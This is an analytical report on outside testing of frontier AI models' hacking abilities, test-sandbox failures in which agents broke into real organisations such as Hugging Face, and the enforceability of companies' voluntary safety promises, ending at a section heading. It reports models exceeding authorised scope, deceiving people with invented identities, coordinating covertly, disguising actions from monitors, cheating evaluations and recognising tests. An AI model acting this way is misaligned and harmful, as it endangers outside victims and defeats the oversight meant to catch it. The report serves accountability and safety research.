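Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI gave the models no human help and that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the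 newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

That advice is a benefit of measurement, since companies can improve their defences whatever OpenAI does with its model. But the test didn't reveal a danger that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, the highest level in its own scheme for cyber capabilities.

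Other outside tests also showed that GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement. Irregular compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" and from 17% to 39% on "Hard". Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The gains on the easy, medium and hard challenges are still good evidence of improvement, and Irregular used its own methods.

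### What a small number of runs can show

Chance affects every run, so the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones may not mean that ability doubled. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run will succeed exactly three times in ten attempts only about a quarter of the time.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as often. The same calculation gives the other intervals in this table.

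| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

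The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap from 26% to 65%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the versions succeeded in nine of 20 runs. If they were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time, so the two results alone can't establish an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version.

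The newer version was probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. AISI's count of completed steps also helps, since a run that gets stuck at step 30 is more impressive than one stuck at step 5.

Zero Energy needs far fewer runs because the difference between the two models is so large. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all. If it were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, there would be a 1 in 455 chance that the older model had all three failures. A dozen runs can distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but they can't reliably rank two models that each succeed about half the time.

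### A disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI and OpenAI reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions. Their disagreement may be the most useful case for judging outside testing, because both published numbers.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company.

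AISI placed the models in a simulated security exercise with limits on what they could attack. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

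GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor who answered properly might have stopped some of the attacks. But a company that runs thousands of agents can't have someone answering every question, so the automated reply wasn't unrealistic.

Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI chose a situation where attacking would help. AISI also counted only completed attacks, and a weaker model might try one and fail, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater skill. But skill can't explain why the model ignored the limits. AISI's test is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to give the model a security task.

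OpenAI had disclosed the problem. Gooding notes that the system card of 3 September included findings from outside testers that conflicted with OpenAI's own scope test. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations and said that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The outside testers contributed by testing a situation in which OpenAI's reassuring average didn't hold.

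AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test. It acknowledged that fully assessing a model also requires finding new kinds of failure, and called this an urgent and open technical question. An outside tester who looks only for known problems may miss new ones, as the developer might.

### Testing without the developer's help

Governments can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it had downloaded and run itself. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions from someone other than their user.

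The first comparison is less damning than it looks, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway. The second matters more to ordinary users, who may not know that their agent is easy to hijack.

In 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. In a broader comparison, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh used a similar estimate to predict that open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

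Testers of open-weight models can take as much time as they like, no developer can ask them to cut a finding, and other researchers can repeat their work. But they test the model only after release, when it's too late to withdraw it, and they don't see the training records. CAISI also has an interest in making Chinese models look weak or unsafe, because it belongs to a department that promotes American technology. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 assessment makes that result harder to dismiss as biased.

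### Short access and outgrown tests

Testers of closed models have much less time. AISI examined the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. At the median speed, 12 Zero Energy runs would take more than a week if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Cost was a smaller obstacle, since 42 runs would come to only about $7,000 at the median price. A few days are enough to run an existing test, but leave little time to investigate something strange or check a fix.

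Models also learn to solve tests faster than AISI can build new ones, as Zero Energy shows. Once every new model solves a range, testers can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous or how much further each could have gone. Irregular's Elite challenges were still hard enough to measure improvement in September, so a government that uses several testers is less likely to run out of hard tests.

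### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more difficult problem because extra time and harder tasks may not solve it. A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also behave worse if it decides that a simulated victim doesn't matter. AISI named evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its September findings. It thought GPT-6 Astra could possibly attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. In one of AISI's own exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs, agents did act against real people and organisations.

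It is hard to hide from an AI agent where it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own tests, and says evaluation awareness limits what they show about GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose without getting caught, the model went undetected. This shows that the model can deceive its testers when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

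Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor. He expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because a model that mentions tests more often may only be writing down more of what it notices. Still, good results on behavioural tests deserve less trust now than they did two years ago.

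Zero Energy is less vulnerable to this objection, because a model can pretend to be worse at hacking than it is but can't fake taking over a network. But it can cheat, and AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run before they count it as a success. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on purpose.

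### Whether testing has changed a release

No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of what AISI or CAISI found. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, but AISI published its evaluation after the company had announced the model. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and stronger safeguards to its own investigation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's test, and AISI published the Zero Energy result about two weeks later.

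OpenAI responded to that result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version. It said the public version had tighter safeguards and that customers had to pass extra checks for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This response fairly describes the difference between a capability test and a safeguard test, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI tightened anything because of AISI.

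Testing may have more influence than the public record suggests. A company could postpone a launch after a bad result, and nobody outside would know. Developers may also fix problems before testing because they expect skilled testers to find them.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the tests, because a researcher can't release one copy of a model with outside testing and another without it, then count the attacks. Epoch AI notes that sceptics have used the public launch of GPT-5.5 as a rough substitute. GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. The warnings about Mythos Preview may have been exaggerated, but GPT-5.5's safeguards, which AISI had helped to test, may also have prevented attacks, and attackers may need time to learn how to use a new model.

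Better records would help more than further debate about what would have happened without outside testing. For each finding, a tester could record whether the developer already knew about it, what the developer changed in response, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. The tester could later publish the totals without describing any weakness.

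## Can the tests themselves be kept safe?

In spring and summer 2026, AI agents taking cyber tests broke into the systems of real organisations. Such tests usually run without a model's normal safeguards, so the main protection for outsiders is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from the outside world. In tests at a developer, a contractor and a government institute, sandboxes failed or had an open internet connection from the start.

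### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but OpenAI reports that they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

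METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The report concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

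Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two incidents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

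OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded a shared software service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board, although other staff had seen agents using one.

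METR's report can't establish why OpenAI reacted so slowly, because the company's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, though the researchers say they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

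### One contractor's mistake at four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six runs used test environments belonging to the security firm Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had live internet access, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that there was none.

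The most serious break-in exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third case, the model broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even though it had identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees a possible improvement but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

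The earliest break-ins happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Irregular notified its other customers in late July. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta learned from this notice that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. The website had the same name as the test's fictional target.

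Google's case was similar. In May, a Gemini model got into three companies' systems with guessed or publicly exposed passwords, and Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Irregular told Google about this in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google confirmed it publicly only in September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had thought disclosure unnecessary because the companies suffered no harm.

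Irregular describes these cases as a single issue. That fairly describes the cause, but several separate organisations were broken into. When four developers use the same contractor, one mistake can affect all of them. Sharing a contractor also helped, because Anthropic's search led to warnings for the other three. If anyone had read the records in April, most of the later break-ins might not have happened.

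### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a single cyber exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters because it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

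On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the platform where most of this had happened, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these figures don't give a reliable rate for either model.

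The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's government waited much longer for a warning in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare's online portal.

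- **18 June:** OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal.
- **August:** OpenAI knew about the access.
- **10 September:** OpenAI reported it to the Australian government.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga also puts the gap between the breach and the notice at 84 days. If OpenAI first learned of the access in August, it took six to eleven weeks to notice and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. OpenAI controlled the second, although it may have needed some of that time to work out what its agents had done. Within three days of identifying its own incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach. The reporting deadlines in EU and American state law wouldn't have helped, because they cover notice to regulators in those places.

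Anthropic was slower in a different case. The Mitiga executive says that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the company didn't discover this for 72 days. Anthropic's July review had looked only at cyber tests.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 23 July had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. By late August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while other work still needed upgrades. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that agents can't reach the internet by compromising a single service.

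It also requires live monitoring of models' written reasoning in any test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders investigated an alert and let the run continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Agents can also interfere with the records that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, although only on a small scale. Testers therefore need at least one set of records that the agent can't reach.

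AISI now requires teams to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is building finer network controls, as well as monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, because some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe there was none.

Anthropic promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its outside test providers, and Google said it had worked with Irregular to change its testing process. Neither statement includes contract terms, which matter because Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between customer and contractor. A good contract would specify who checks the internet connection before a test, who watches the run, who can stop it and who tells the victims.

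### A shared standard without an enforcer

American officials were still outlining the problem in May 2026, judging by the subtitle of Raunak and Cihon's (2026) presentation *AI Incident Management*, "Sketching the Problem Space". The closest thing to a common standard came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the recommended precautions. Testers should limit agents to approved internet destinations, send all traffic through a monitored gateway and have a fast way to shut an agent down. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also assess the risks beforehand, and start or resume a test only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied.

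The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, including implicit ones. This definition probably covers the Irregular cases, because the real companies were clearly outside the intended exercise. But Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and had set no limits on where they could look, so a contractor could argue that the agent was following instructions.

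The Mitiga executive reasonably objects that the practices are written for organisations that train or test agents, but none of the known victims was doing either when the agents reached it. Hugging Face and the Australian government needed to know whom to call and how soon they would hear from the tester. A standard for testers could include a deadline for telling victims.

The practices are voluntary, so nobody enforces them. The companies that signed the Accord could adopt them as minimum standards and have their outside auditors check compliance. Irregular, a contractor, and AISI, a government institute, didn't sign it, so Irregular would be bound only by its contracts with customers and AISI only by its own rules. It is unclear whether the European Commission can demand a secure sandbox, because the AI Act's exemption for testing is disputed.

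METR has proposed independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes, which METR's August report did not do. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower early investigations could be used to publish basic facts sooner. An investigator without legal powers would still need the company's permission to enter.

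### How realistic a test needs to be

Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) argue that the most capable models may need air-gapped tests, with no connection to outside networks. Air-gapping would probably have prevented every break-in described here. But real attackers look things up and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. Isolation may also make it easier for the model to recognise a test and change its behaviour.

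AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra suggests a compromise. The agents could attack simulated internet targets, so AISI discovered the model's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks without putting real software projects at risk. But a convincing imitation of the internet is expensive to build, and the model may have detected that this one was fake.

Other precautions hardly reduce realism. A monitor that only watches doesn't change what the model can do, and stopping a run after the agent has left the permitted area loses little useful information. Testers can also remove broken tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing all of them would go too far, because a very hard task may reveal a new ability. Testers could instead let a model report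 that a task seems impossible and give it credit when it is right.

Clear limits in the instructions are also easy to add. Anthropic thinks they would probably have kept its models off the internet. But AISI found with GPT-6 Astra that such limits aren't enough on their own.

OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Adding these safeguards to every test would protect outsiders but could defeat the purpose of a capability test, so testers who leave them out need stronger isolation instead.

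These cases don't show which of governments, developers or contractors is the safest tester. AISI noticed its problem within three days, faster than the others, but it had chosen to leave the internet connection open. Whoever runs the test has to build the sandbox before knowing how capable the model is. AISI underestimated the models that solved Zero Energy, and testers who similarly underestimate a model may build a sandbox too weak to contain it.

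## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and watched them closely. California's attorney general is now suing the company, partly over those assurances. The case bears on a disagreement between supporters of voluntary agreements and supporters of legislation about how often companies keep promises that no law requires them to keep.

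### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers before release;
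- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

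The promises had no deadlines. The companies were to start at once and continue until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market, so a company could have argued that a model no better than GPT-4 was exempt. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

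The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, were narrower and easier to check. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), as well as the largest American developers. A few more signed later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but usually only the company can tell whether a model has come close to the limit.

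### How researchers scored the 2023 promises

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays for reports of flaws in its AI systems. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

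The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the developers that matter most for frontier safety did better than average.

The companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such content received full marks. The eight that did make it averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

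The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, published nothing that earned a point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon earned one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48 (three per company). That is about 17%, the average Wang and colleagues give in their summary. They give 22.9% in their results, which doesn't match the scores they report for individual companies.

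MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion in an earlier check, on the first anniversary of the promises. Six of the seven original signatories answered its questions. The magazine found progress on watermarking and on testing models by attacking them before release, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies have not become more open since. It scores developers on 100 indicators, such as what they disclose about training data and a model's effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. The index also measures openness in general, whether or not a company promised it.

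### What public documents cannot show

A score of zero in the White House study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how, and only the promise on public reporting required publication. The 17% for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies left their models unprotected, but it does show that outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were protected.

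A good score can also be misleading. Companies received a point for taking a constructive step even if they also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Nobody tested whether published security policies worked, so OpenAI's top score in 2024 would not have helped anyone predict that its sandbox would fail in 2026.

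Such a study also can't show which actions companies took because of a promise and which they would have taken anyway. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it made any promises to the White House. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps them market the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly six months after making a promise and explain what they changed because of it.

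### Frameworks that came on time, late or not at all

About a dozen companies had published a safety framework by the Paris summit, the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the commitments or within days of them, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the final weeks before the summit. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline.

xAI met it with a draft that it promised to revise within three months. It missed that second deadline, in May 2025, and published the finished framework in August. A simple count of published frameworks would record xAI as punctual.

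Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as a release. On 25 March 2025, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, its name for a system card. It published a short card about three weeks later, which critics complained contained little about safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and it had treated the March version as an experiment that did not yet need full documentation. But people could already use the model, so any dangers the card should have described were already present. If a company can postpone its safety report by labelling a product experimental, the promise has little force in the weeks when outsiders most need the report.

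### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic made the strongest promise of any large developer and then withdrew it. In September 2023, its first safety framework committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

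Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with published safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. Its main reason was that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. The less careful developers would then set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

The argument is plausible, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. The new position also fits poorly with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep tolerable, because that commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

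In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly, and nobody has shown that it had already reached the point where the old policy required a pause. The case helps supporters of legislation more than it helps their opponents, since a company can't repeal a statute when the market changes. But it also supports Anthropic's view that a pause needs to bind everyone, which Dario Amodei argued again in September.

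Companies have sometimes stopped work without having pledged to. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day it began its review in July 2026, and OpenAI shut down work on the models behind the Hugging Face attack. Both acted after an incident, when continuing would have been hard to defend, whereas a pledge to pause is meant to take effect before one.

### Models for government testers

The best evidence that companies keep voluntary promises is that they have supplied models to government testers. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government as of the end of 2024, because only those two had testing agreements with the US institute. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements too.

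Developers have also kept supplying models after unwelcome results. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions. Two months later, OpenAI supplied AISI with GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. A company that cooperated only for good publicity might have refused.

The 17-day interruption in September is harder to classify. The companies withheld new models from AISI because the White House asked them to. The episode therefore tells us more about whether companies will keep a promise to one government when another objects than about their good faith.

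### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can have legal force without a new AI law. American consumer law forbids businesses from misleading the public, even in statements they were not required to make. If a developer falsely tells customers that it monitors every test, a state can sue over that statement even if no law requires monitoring.

States were already using this law against OpenAI before the summer's break-ins became public. Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and its claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

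California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

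### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first suit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

One claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. He says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite signs that agents had escaped. To win on deception, he has to show that the statements were likely to mislead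 the public, but not that any customer relied on them.

The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the risk unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's value to society. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could succeed even if the court found that OpenAI had never misled anyone.

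Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

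OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major developers have found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

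Pusateri is right that other developers' models also broke into real systems. That might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, if the company can show its precautions were normal for the industry. It is a weak defense against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. One likely reason is that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. For this incident, a general law against misleading the public has been more useful to California than its frontier AI law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

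The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $200,000 each. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion each. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to test and develop its models safely. That order could matter more than the penalties, because it would legally require OpenAI to do what it had previously only promised. As of early December, no court has ruled on either claim.

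### The Federal Trade Commission and the Accord

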